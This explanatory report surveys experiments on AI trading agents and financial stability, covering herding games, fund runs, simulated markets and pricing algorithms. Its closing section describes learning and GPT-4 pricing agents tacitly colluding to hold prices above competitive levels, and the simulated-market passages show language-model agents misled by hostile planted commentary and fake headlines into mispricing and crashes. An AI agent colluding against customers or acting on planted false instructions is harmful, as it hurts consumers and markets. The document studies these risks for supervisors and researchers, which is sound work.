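A trader sees both other people's trades and a price that those trades have already moved. Whether to follow the others depends on how much of their information is already in the price. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models in a game where a trader can calculate exactly how much that is.

Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, copied an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders take part. In each of eight rounds, a computer picks one trader who has not yet traded and shows that trader a private signal, either white, suggesting the asset is worth 100, or blue, suggesting it is worth 0. The signal is right 70%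 of the time. The trader then buys one unit, sells one or does nothing. Everyone sees the trade and the new price, but not the signal.

Before each pick, every trader says what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. Someone who would buy in both cases is ignoring their own information. Cipriani and Guarino counted this as herding if most earlier trades were purchases, and as contrarian trading if most were sales.

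The game has two main versions, and in both a computerised market maker sets the price. In the fast-price version, the market maker treats every trade as reflecting a trader's private signal and moves the price accordingly. In the slow-price version, it assumes only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the asset, although traders with a signal know that something has. It therefore treats most trades as random and barely moves the price.

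### When following the crowd pays

Herding is rational when the earlier trades are stronger evidence than a trader's own signal and the price does not yet reflect them, but irrational when the trader would expect to earn more by using the signal.

In one slow-price round, the earlier traders' decisions were buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy and buy, and the price was 62. A purchase is about 2.26 times as likely if the asset is worth 100 as if it is worth 0. The sale cancels one of the four purchases, so the odds that the asset is worth 100 are 2.26³, or about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal, which is bad news, multiplies those odds by 3/7, reducing them to 4.9 to 1. The expected value is then 83, so a trader with a blue signal should still buy at 62.

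Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that Hansen and Lee tested, would have sold. Its explanation was that a blue signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so its expected value is 30. This valuation would be correct if nobody had traded yet.

The same six trades would have pushed the fast price to about 93, which reverses the best choice for a trader with a blue signal.

| After the same six trades | Slow price | Fast price |
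|---|---|---|
| Price | 62 | 93 |
| Expected value with a white signal | 96 | 97 |
| Expected value with a blue signal | 83 | 84 |
| Best choice with a blue signal | Buy (herd) | Sell |

These values assume that the earlier traders followed their own signals, as nearly all the models did in the slow-price game. If the later buyers had copied the first two, their purchases would have added no information.

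### How the models traded

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all eight traders in four sessions of each version. The prompt contained the rules, the current price, the earlier trades, and the agent's own past choices and explanations. The table compares the models' average with the professionals' results. Cipriani and Guarino did not publish a full breakdown of herding and contrarian trades, so Hansen and Lee estimated the human figures by simulation in a revised version of their paper (2026).

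| Share of decisions | People, fast price | Models, fast price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on white and sold on blue | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | about 5% | 0% | about 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd whatever the signal | about 9% | 9% | about 2% | 0% |

The models never herded, and the professionals rarely did. With the slow price, herding was the profitable choice in about 40% of the professionals' decisions, but they herded in only about a tenth of those cases. The larger difference is that the models used their own signals much more consistently. The eight copies in a session all faced the same price and the same earlier trades, so the effective sample is smaller than it appears.

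The models avoided herding mostly by ignoring the information in other traders' trades. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, they valued the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 or 30. This also explains their contrarian trades. When the fast price had fallen to 15.52, some agents bought even with a blue signal because they still valued the asset at 30, although it was worth about 7 given the earlier trades. Such buying slows a fall in price even when the fall is justified.

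Newer models may do this calculation correctly. If so, they would herd more than these models whenever prices lag behind the information in trades.

### Telling the models when to herd

The standard prompt explained the payoffs but gave no advice. Results changed little when Hansen and Lee told the models to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits, so they added the optimal action to the prompt. Whenever their formula favoured herding, they told the models that "it is optimal to follow the herd and buy regardless of the signal", or gave the equivalent advice to sell.

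With the slow price, the models then herded in 47% of decisions on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 each herded in 75%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40%. Nova Pro never herded, and usually chose not to trade when the advice contradicted its signal.

Average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units per decision. That gain is probably overstated, because the formula counts every purchase as evidence of a good signal, even when the prompt recommended buying regardless of the signal.

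In the revised paper, Hansen and Lee also simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trading periods each, using the decision rates from the experiments. Prices approached the true value faster with the original AI agents than with people. With the agents told when to herd, the typical slow-price market did even better, but a few markets settled on the wrong value. Three-quarters of these slow-price markets ended within 0.13 of the true value, while the worst was off by 99.99. An average over a few dozen test runs could easily miss such failures.

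### Signals that copies misread together

Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. Using green for good news and red for bad made little difference. When they reversed the colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, even though the prompt stated what each colour meant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results hardly changed.

This kind of mistake can move a market without any herding, because the copies share the disposition to make it. If the asset is worth 100, about 70% of the copies receive the good signal, misread it and sell, and the price falls towards 0.

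The game also made the agents more independent than they might be in practice, because the computer drew a separate signal for each one. Agents that rely on their own signals then make varied trades, but a thousand copies relying on the same headline would trade together. In the revised paper, Hansen and Lee acknowledge that AI could make market reactions more alike if traders use it to decide whether news is good or bad.

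### A fund that investors can run on

Investors in a fund run may not see what others do before they have to decide whether to withdraw their money. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave this decision to Q-learning agents and language models in *Ex Machina*.

Their fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can leave early. An investor who leaves receives 1. An investor who stays receives

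2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

Here *W* is the number of investors who leave, and θ, the "fundamental", measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. The fund must sell 1.25 in assets for every 1 it pays out, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody else leaves, exactly 1 when 20 others leave, and 0.79 when all 29 others leave. An investor should therefore stay if fewer than 20 others will leave, and leave if more than 20 will. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Whatever the others do, leaving is best below that range and staying is best above it.

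In a second version, the fund can default, and θ is the probability that its investments pay off. If they fail, investors who stay receive nothing. The average payoffs are the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should make the same choices.

### How learning agents talk themselves out of a sound fund

Without default risk, the Q-learning agents coordinated almost perfectly. All left when θ was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was above. This is the threshold at which an investor should switch if each of the others is equally likely to stay or leave.

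With default risk, the Q-learning investors all left even at values of θ where staying was the better choice whatever the others did, and they began to stay only at a θ of about 0.85. The main warning in the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, is that Q-learning investors run even on strong funds. This warning applies only to the version with default risk.

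This happens because of how the agents learn. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying then pays 2 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.6. The agents' learning rate is 0.1, so each default cuts an agent's estimate of the value of staying by 10%. Five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from leaving. Such streaks are rare, but some can be expected over the 500,000 rounds of training.

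The agent now leaves, so it no longer sees the rounds in which staying pays 2. It could correct its estimate only by sometimes staying at random, which it does less often as training continues. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

Each departure also makes the remaining agents more likely to leave. If the other 29 have left, staying pays only 1.05 on average, and a single default can lower an estimate of 1.05 to below 1.

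All three causes of joint action contribute to this run. A default affects every remaining investor at once, the agents all learn by the same rule, and each departure lowers the payoff for those who stay. Each agent builds its own table of estimates rather than sharing a trained model, so checking only for a common base model would miss the risk of a run.

The results depend heavily on the settings. When Anand and colleagues let investors recover 0.75 in a default and kept the average payoff unchanged, investors switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower. Agents with lower learning rates took longer to stop choosing to stay. At a θ of 0.8, nearly all of the slowest learners were still staying when training ended.

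The researchers contrast this result with experiments in which pricing algorithms learn to collude, which raises their profits. The investors in this experiment instead settle on an outcome that leaves all of them worse off.

### Identical models that disagree

For the language-model investors, Anand and colleagues used 30 copies of DeepSeek-R1, calling each separately with the same prompt and with sampling randomness set to zero. When θ was low enough or high enough to make one choice clearly best, the copies all made the same choice. In the range with two equilibria, some left and others stayed. Default risk barely affected their choices, because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from individual defaults.

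Their written reasoning shows that they understood the payoffs. At a θ of 0.6, for example, they correctly worked out that staying and leaving pay the same if 20 others leave. But they disagreed about what the others would do. At a θ of 0.55, the copies that stayed expected everyone to choose the best outcome for the group. The copies that left expected the group to play safe, assumed each investor had a 50% chance of leaving, or prepared for the worst. As θ rose, more copies expected the others to stay.

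Identical copies can differ in this way because separate calls to a model involve tiny numerical differences, even when the sampling temperature is zero. When the arguments for two answers are almost equally strong, such a difference can change which answer a long chain of reasoning reaches.

The ECB summary calls this behaviour unpredictable, which is true of a single copy, but in a large group the differences between copies mostly cancel out. The harder problem is that the share of copies that leave can change with the prompt. Copies left less often when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investing, perhaps because financial language makes the model more cautious.

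### Why private signals helped

In another version, each investor saw a private estimate of θ, off by up to 0.05 in either direction, instead of θ itself. All 30 copies now reasoned in the same way. Each expected the others to leave if their estimates were below some cutoff and to stay otherwise.

An investor can use a private estimate of θ to predict the other investors' estimates. If the estimate is 0.62, the true value lies between 0.57 and 0.67, so the other estimates lie between 0.52 and 0.72. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell how many of the others are below it, and in the theory treats every number of departures from 0 to 29 as equally likely. Staying and leaving then have the same average payoff when θ is about 0.57, which is the cutoff.

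The copies shared a rule but did not always act the same way. In one round at θ = 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. The theory predicts that 21 or 22 would leave on average. Across the full range of θ, though, the share that left followed the theory closely.

The models may have recognised a textbook problem. Economists have studied this kind of game since the 1990s, and some of the copies named the theory in their explanations. The prompt also specified how the signals were generated, which no real fund could tell its investors. Anand and colleagues did not test private signals with an everyday description of the fund, so it is unclear whether scattered, informal information would have the same effect.

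### Why these agents herded less than the song recommenders

In the song experiment, copies of one model drifted towards whatever earlier agents had recommended. Hansen and Lee's agents ignored earlier trades even when following them would have been profitable.

The type of model probably does not explain this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro are non-reasoning models, the type that followed the crowd most in the song experiment. The price does not explain it either. A rising price makes it less attractive to follow other buyers, but in a third version of the trading game, where the price never moved, the models still bought on white and sold on blue more than 99% of the time.

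The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. When a signal has a stated accuracy of 70%, the model can do a simple calculation, but song lyrics give an agent no basis for deciding how much weight to put on its own taste against a count of recommendations. Llama 3's results with the reversed colours support this, because the model began to herd in some rounds once the signal was confusing.

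The wording of the trading prompt may also have contributed. It asked what the agent would do with a white signal and then with a blue one, which invites different answers. The professionals also had to answer for both colours, so this does not undermine the comparison with people, but it does make the contrast with the song experiment less informative.

The models made almost the same choices whether the game's currency was worthless or worth a million pounds per unit. What agents are rewarded for may matter more than the amount. They converged in the letter-naming game, which rewarded them for matching one another, whereas the trading game rewards them for judging the asset correctly.

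### From a game to a market

Both experiments leave out many of the ways that selling causes more selling. In the trading game, each agent trades one unit once, without borrowed money, and the market maker always accepts the order. No agent can be forced to sell or be unable to find a buyer. How often agents herd in such a game is therefore weak evidence about the loop gain in a live market.

The investors in the fund game decide only once and don't see one another's withdrawals. In a real fund, investors who stayed could hear about early withdrawals. Suppose θ is 0.6 and 12 of the 30 investors leave on the first day. If the remaining 18 hear about it and expect more than eight others to follow, leaving becomes the better choice for each of them. A split among copies could then lead to a full run.

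Neither experiment tested how different kinds of agent affect one another. Each of Hansen and Lee's sessions used a single model, and Anand and colleagues kept Q-learning agents and language models in separate populations. In a mixed population, Q-learning agents that leave after a default might cause language models to leave too, or the language models might stay and keep the fund going.

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to run a broader test. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will watch how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time.

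The BIS says the project's aims include finding out what makes agents act alike, whether stress amplifies this, and which interventions change it. In her June speech, Breeden said the work would examine which features of an agent's design could cause herding. She said it could also explore whether agents' goals might include public policy objectives, and whether markets need a way to stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse. The project was still under way in June, and the published descriptions contain no findings.

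## Simulated markets with many AI traders

The trading and fund games ended before one agent's sale could set off much further selling. In a simulated market, agents trade over many rounds, and each round's orders change the price they see in the next.

### How a simulated market runs

Ross and colleagues built one of the simplest versions. At the start of a round, every agent receives the current price, a few recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of what the asset is worth. It answers with buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares. The software adds up the orders and changes the price:

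new price = old price + δ × (buy orders − sell orders) / number of agents

The number δ sets the price impact, which is higher in a thin market. The agents then receive the new price, and the loop repeats.

Suppose an asset worth $120 trades at $100, and every agent orders 1.5 shares for each dollar of the gap, or 30 shares. If δ is 0.1, the price rises by $3. The gap is now $17, so each agent next orders 25.5 shares and the price rises by $2.55. Every round closes 15% of the remaining gap, so half of the original gap is gone within five rounds. If only a fifth of the agents trade this way and the rest trade at random, halving the gap takes about 23 rounds.

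Whether such agreement helps depends on δ, which the modeller chooses. If the market were so thin that each round's orders moved the price by 2.5 times the gap between price and value, the price would go from $100 to $150, then to $75, then to $187.50. The agents would be right about the asset's value in every round, but their orders would push the price further from it each time.

### Agents with good and bad information

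Ross and colleagues ran markets of 100 rounds in which the asset's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each market contained one language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0, along with noise traders, which buy and sell at random.

As the language-model agents' share of the market rose, the average gap between price and value shrank for all three models. With no noise traders left, the gap was about $1.30 to $2.10. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the weakest of the three on general tests, kept the price closest to value because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, traded most cautiously and had the largest average gap.

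The improvement is unsurprising because the agents received an estimate of the value and the noise traders did not. A simple program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have helped. The result shows that the models can use a good signal, but not that they could work out an asset's value themselves.

In a second experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. Neutral commentary, a mix of generic remarks, did little harm. In the hostile version, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When language models made up the whole market, the hostile commentary raised the pricing error to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value was 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini, down from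 100% for all three with the neutral commentary.

Because the commentary told the agents which way to adjust, the experiment tests obedience to a false instruction more than judgment of ambiguous news. But obedience alone does not seem to explain the size of the error. Agents that fully accepted the lower figure would have aimed for prices about $21 to $24 too low on average. With noise traders alone, nothing pulls the price towards a new value, so a price that started at $100 would have been wrong by at least $10 on average. The error with the AI agents was five to seven times as large, or at least $50 to $70. The agents therefore seem to have pushed the price well past the level they were told to use, perhaps by selling in response to its fall. Hiding recent prices from them would show whether reactions to other agents' trades had added to the common shock.

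No simulated market contained more than one model, so the simulation cannot show whether a mix would be safer. A mix might not have helped much against the hostile commentary, which misled all three models in separate markets.

### A market of AI advisers

Kohli simulated thousands of clients whose AI advisers manage their savings. These advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. Their opinions are random numbers, which Kohli made about as correlated as the opinions of real language models.

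The market has 20 large US stocks. Their returns before the agents trade come from stretches of real history between 1990 and 2022. Each day, the agents update their opinions of the stocks. An agent adjusts a client's portfolio to match its opinions only if the client starts a conversation that day, which clients are more likely to do after a large market move.

An automatic risk check then runs for every client. Half of the agents use a volatility target, which cuts the client's stock holdings when prices swing more than the client's limit allows. Three in ten use a drawdown rule, which halves those holdings after they fall 15% from their peak. The agents trade on the same day, and their orders move prices according to the square-root law. This price impact fades by 5% a day.

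Kohli measures the tail loss, the amount by which the agents' own trades lower the market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The tail loss was 62 basis points (0.62%) when the agents held 1% of the market, 141 when they held 5%, and 216 when they held 15%.

The square-root law largely explains this growth. Under that law alone, a fifteenfold increase in market share would multiply the loss by about 3.9, and the simulated loss grew by a factor of 3.5. In another version, Kohli made impact proportional to sales and gave every agent a risk rule. The tail loss then grew almost in proportion to market share, from 308 basis points at a 5% share to 1,052 at 20%.

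These losses hardly show up in everyday statistics such as yearly volatility, which was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents held 15% of the market. A supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

### Why risk rules outweigh opinions

An adviser that prefers one stock usually buys it by selling another. Even if every client receives the same opinion, money moves between stocks and the overall market changes little. A trader following a risk rule instead sells some of everything it holds.

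The volatility targets also give very different clients nearly the same threshold. Kohli sets each target at 20% multiplied by the share of the portfolio normally in stocks. A client with 60% in stocks has a target of 12%, and one with 90% has 18%. But the second portfolio is about one and a half times as volatile, so both clients reach their targets when the market's volatility is about 20%.

All the agents estimate volatility with the same formula. A one-day market fall of 4% would raise their estimate from 20% to 25%, and a portfolio already at its volatility limit would have to cut its stock holdings by a fifth. If the agents hold 5% of the market and half of them follow such a limit, they must sell 0.5% of the market, which is more than a normal day's trading in this model. Selling one day's normal volume lowers prices by about 1.6% more.

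Most of this joint selling comes from a common shock and a shared rule, and there is little sign of a cascade. A volatility estimate of 25% already implies daily moves of about 1.6%, so the agents' own sales do not raise the estimate. Kohli's estimate of the loop gain reached only 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%, even with proportional price impact, a risk rule for every agent and a 20% market share.

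Timing also affects tail loss. Kohli compared these agents with a traditional automated adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client once a month, with the reviews spread over different days. The agents' tail loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times the adviser's.

By contrast, market-wide losses did not rise when fewer companies supplied the opinions. When agents traded heavily on their opinions, the tail loss was 144 basis points with a single company supplying them and 205 with fully independent opinions.

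Kohli attributes this odd result to the square-root law. Suppose traders' opinions have led to 9 units of buying in one stock and 9 units of selling in another. The first price rises by 3 and the second falls by 3. If a risk rule then triggers the sale of one more unit of each, the changes become +2.83 and −3.16, and the average falls by only 0.17. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would lower both prices by 1.

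The evidence for this explanation is thin. The effect should vanish with proportional impact. The estimated benefit of concentration was smaller in that case, but the margins of error overlap widely. The explanation also assumes that a stock already under heavy selling still has buyers.

### When one provider is wrong

Concentration matters much more when a provider makes a mistake. Kohli made some or all of the agents too pessimistic for five days and compared each market with an otherwise identical one without the error.

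| Source of the error | Share of agents affected | Fall caused, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 19 |
| Largest provider to businesses | 40% | 67 |
| Dominant consumer chatbot | 80% | 105 |
| Every provider | 100% | about 122 |

Splitting the market among ten providers therefore limits the damage from one faulty or compromised model, but it does not protect against a false story that misleads every model.

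These errors were also opinions, and they moved the whole market because they were about stocks in general. Kohli's conclusion about risk rules therefore depends on the assumption that everyday opinions mostly compare one stock with another. A language model that advised a million clients to move into cash after reading an alarming headline would not fit that assumption.

### Replaying past crashes

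Kohli also replayed the actual daily returns from seven periods of market stress, with agents holding 10% of the market. The table shows five of these periods.

| Period | Fall without the agents | Change in the fall, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | +858 |
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | +253 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | +178 |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −15 |
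| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 |

In 2020, the agents would have deepened the fall from about 40% to 48%. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought back before the low point, so the final fall was no deeper. Risk rules like these may therefore be most dangerous in a sudden crash.

The 2020 figure may be too high, because Kohli treats the actual returns as if automated selling had not affected them. Funds that managed up to $2 trillion already used some form of volatility control, so the historical fall probably includes the effect of sales much like those the simulation adds. Bargain hunters in the simulation also do not respond to the extra decline.

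A 10% share is also far above current levels. The largest digital advice platform that Kohli cites has $344.6 billion under advice, well under 1% of the value of the US stock market.

### An index of fragility

A supervisor cannot see every client's portfolio, so Kohli proposes an index that uses only totals and public prices:

index = 10,000 × *Y* × σ × √*q* / (1 − *g*)

Here *q* measures how much the agents' combined net orders vary from day to day, as a fraction of normal trading volume. σ is the market's daily volatility, *Y* is an estimate of price impact, and *g* is the loop gain. If *Y* is 1, daily volatility is 1.2%, *q* is 4% and the loop gain is zero, the index is 24, and quadrupling *q* would double the index.

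Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings, using the first half of each run to forecast the tail loss in the second. Among the 80 markets set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail loss, compared with 23% for the agents' market share and none for provider concentration. Leaving out the loop gain made no difference, which again suggests that cascades play a small part in these markets.

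This test favours the index, because its formula and the simulated markets use the same law of price impact. A test on real orders would be more convincing, but large-scale data on AI advisers' combined trading do not yet exist.

### Roles, beliefs and rumours

Language models can adopt different trading styles when prompted to. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had eight GPT-4o agents trade through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The prompts assigned roles such as value investor, optimist or market maker (a trader that offers both to buy and to sell). The agents kept to their roles even when they lost money.

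In two of the markets, the share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 per round and cash earned 5% per round, so the share was worth 1.40 / 0.05, or $28. The price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds when trading opened at $14, but stayed far above $28 when trading opened at $56. Lopez-Lira concludes that under these conditions the agents corrected underpricing better than overpricing.

The mix of agents may explain the difference. Two of the eight had instructions to believe the price should be higher, and none had instructions to believe it should be lower. Agents also could not sell shares they did not own, which limited how far a sceptic could push the price down. A sample prompt elsewhere in the paper shows a price dropping from $56 to $28 in one round, so the outcome probably varies with the set-up. Lopez-Lira warns that similar models with similar prompts could trade alike and destabilise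 a market, but the paper does not measure this.

In *TwinMarket*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a social network. They created 100 GPT-4o investors with profiles based on real users of a Chinese investing site. The agents read news, posted on a forum, and traded ten stock indexes over five simulated months in 2023. Prices and the agents' optimism rose and then collapsed together. Yang and colleagues describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which optimistic agents buy, which raises the price and makes them more optimistic.

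Yang and colleagues then replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent these first to the best-connected agents. The agents' beliefs became gloomier, prices dropped, and the ratio of sales to purchases rose from 0.495 to 0.997. The researchers call this panic selling, but the agents went from buying about twice as often as they sold to doing both about equally often.

The rumour experiment changed the news but kept the forum, so it cannot separate the effect of bad news from the effect of other agents' reactions. A third version with the same rumours but no forum would help separate them.

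A larger market of 1,000 agents closely followed the real indexes' overall trend, but GPT-4o may already have known how those stocks had moved. The agents read real news from the period, and the model's training data extend to about October 2023.

### Agents that miss the same things

Agents can also share a weakness that does not show up in their everyday forecasts. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, divide forecasting into two steps. An agent first reduces the market to a set of features, called its representation, and then weights those features to produce a forecast.

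Suppose two trading agents look only at a market's recent trend. One expects the trend to continue and the other expects it to reverse, so a comparison of their forecasts would count them as diverse. But neither will notice if borrowing in the market has become dangerously high. Agents that different firms adapted from the same base model could share such a blind spot.

Qiu and Han prove that the gap between two forecasts can be no larger than the sum of two terms:

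(difference in weights × size of the features) + (size of the weights × difference in features)

If the features are identical, the second term is zero. They therefore expect shared representations to reduce disagreement in a crisis, and the danger to begin before agents become identical.

The inequality alone does not imply this, because it sets only an upper limit. Suppose one of the two agents forecasts half of the recent trend and the other forecasts minus half. Their forecasts are one percentage point apart after a 1% fall and ten points apart after a 10% fall, so their disagreement grows even though they share a feature.

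Qiu and Han propose a good test but report no results from it. They would build two groups of agents with equally varied forecasts, one with similar representations and one with different representations, and run both through a calm period and then a series of shocks. If only the group with similar representations sold together under stress, tests that compare models' answers to ordinary questions would miss an important risk.

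### How much the modeller decides

In simulations built on language models, the modeller controls behaviour through prompts, which are unreliable. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TwinMarket and another simulator, StockAgent, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. They held the market constant and described investors as increasingly cautious. In five of six cases, the average order grew at some step towards greater caution. For one type of investor, it rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of wealth between the two most cautious descriptions.

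Each average came from only ten decisions, so chance may explain some of the reversals. But in 44% of comparisons, trades differed more between two descriptions with the same meaning than they usually did between repeated runs of one description. A simulated crash could therefore depend on wording that the modeller thought was unimportant.

Cao and colleagues prefer a design in which a language model reads the news once for each type of investor, and formulas turn that reading into orders for individual agents. This saves money and makes caution easy to adjust, but every investor of a type gets the same reading, apart from a little random noise. Researchers can therefore use such a market to study the effects of a shared disposition, but not to measure how often separate agents would share one.

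Assumptions about traders' habits can matter just as much. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) studied flash crashes, which are very fast, deep price falls that largely reverse within minutes or hours. Crashes occurred in 17.6% of simulated runs when a language model suggested the trading habits, compared with 0.8% when the habits were drawn from broad random ranges.

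How a simulation supplies liquidity may be its most important design choice. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, varied whether standing offers to buy and sell stayed near an asset's true value or followed its latest price. Some of the simulated investors held stock worth eight times their own money. None of them had to sell when offers stayed near the true value. When offers followed the price, forced sales continued throughout the run without any bad news or other outside shock, and one side of the order book was empty 66% of the time.

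The change between these extremes was gradual. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found a much sharper change when they showed language-model agents a fake headline. Crashes were rare with 100 agents and certain with 300, probably because the headline made the agents sell together, so the outcome depended mainly on whether their combined sales exceeded what buyers could absorb. With some other false reports, one model's agents held instead of selling, and no crash followed.

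A simulation is therefore most useful for comparing two markets that differ in one respect. Kohli, for example, compared daily and monthly risk checks for advisers with the same opinions. The size of a simulated loss is less reliable. With the agents' share fixed at 5%, the tail loss in Kohli's simulation was 93 basis points when price impact was half the usual level and 309 when it was one and a half times that level. Even at the usual level, the loss was 141 basis points in the main runs and about 190 in later ones.

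Real trading records could narrow these choices. Economists have measures of herding, including one that compares the share of traders buying a stock with the share expected if they acted independently. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, none of the studies it reviewed had applied such a measure to agents in a live market.

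## Algorithmic collusion in experiments and real markets

Agents that react to one another can also settle slowly into a pattern of behavior that benefits them at others' expense. In tacit collusion, for example, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. Research on tacit collusion includes some of the most direct tests of what happens when interacting agents run on different models.

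### Why a price cut may not pay

Most of the experiments use one standard market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and each of 100 customers buys from one seller or from neither. The demand formula comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020):

seller 1's share of customers = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

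The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The competitive benchmark, $1.47, is the price at which neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its own price. The monopoly benchmark, $1.92, is the price a single owner of both firms would choose. The table gives profits per period, calculated from unrounded prices.

| | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
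| Both charge $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

If both charge $1.92, A can gain 7.4 by cutting its price. But B may respond by charging $1.47 from then on. A's best reply is to charge $1.47 too, so it loses 11.5 in every later period. Let δ be the weight A gives to a profit one period later. The future losses add up to 11.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 7.4 if δ is above 0.39. Even a single period of punishment at $1.47 is enough to deter the cut if δ is above about 0.65.

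Punishment can deter a seller from cutting its price only if the rival notices the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the condition for collusion when the rival detects cuts with probability ρ. The expected losses from punishment shrink in proportion to ρ, so if B notices only a quarter of A's cuts, A's δ must be above 0.72 for the threat to deter A.

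This argument shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will reach them. Two patient sellers could also stay at $1.47, or at many prices in between, so researchers have to run the algorithms to find out which prices they settle on.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning programs in this market. Each program's "situation" was the pair of prices from the previous period, so it could learn to respond to a rival's price cut. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a low price with low prices of their own, and the punishment faded over several periods. Denicolò and Calvano (2019), two members of the team, emphasise in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* that the programs learned these strategies by trial and error.

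One objection is that such programs learn too slowly to matter. Keppo and colleagues, following the original experiment, consider a program to have finished learning only when its preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. At one price a day, that would take 274 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rivals might not behave like the real ones.

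A deeper objection is that the high prices may come from the hot stove effect, the learning failure that made Q-learning investors run on sound funds. After a few unlucky tries at a lower price, two programs could both avoid it and keep their prices high, even though neither would punish the other for a price cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this dispute. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, found that too little exploration can produce prices that only look collusive. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices.

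Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that the programs in an earlier version of the Asker study explored mechanically, and that programs of the same type do learn genuine collusion when they explore randomly. In their later paper, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they accept that prices sometimes rise above the competitive level even where collusion is impossible by design. They examine how the amount and type of exploration separate such cases from genuine collusion.

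The reply defends the original finding but narrows it, because a high price alone no longer counts as proof of collusion. A better test is to force one program to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates. If it doesn't, a program that explored a little more might learn that cutting its price is profitable, and the high price would collapse.

Sellers that use learning methods other than Q-learning often compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven such methods, all standard, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One method, UCB, favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain, and two UCB sellers kept prices near the maximum. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. The incentive to undercut is stronger in this market than in the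 one above, so the result does not contradict Calvano and colleagues, but it suggests that collusion depends on both the learning method and the market.

### Language-model sellers

Language models don't need such a training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the standard market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or reveal that its rival was a program.

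Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first also told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales.

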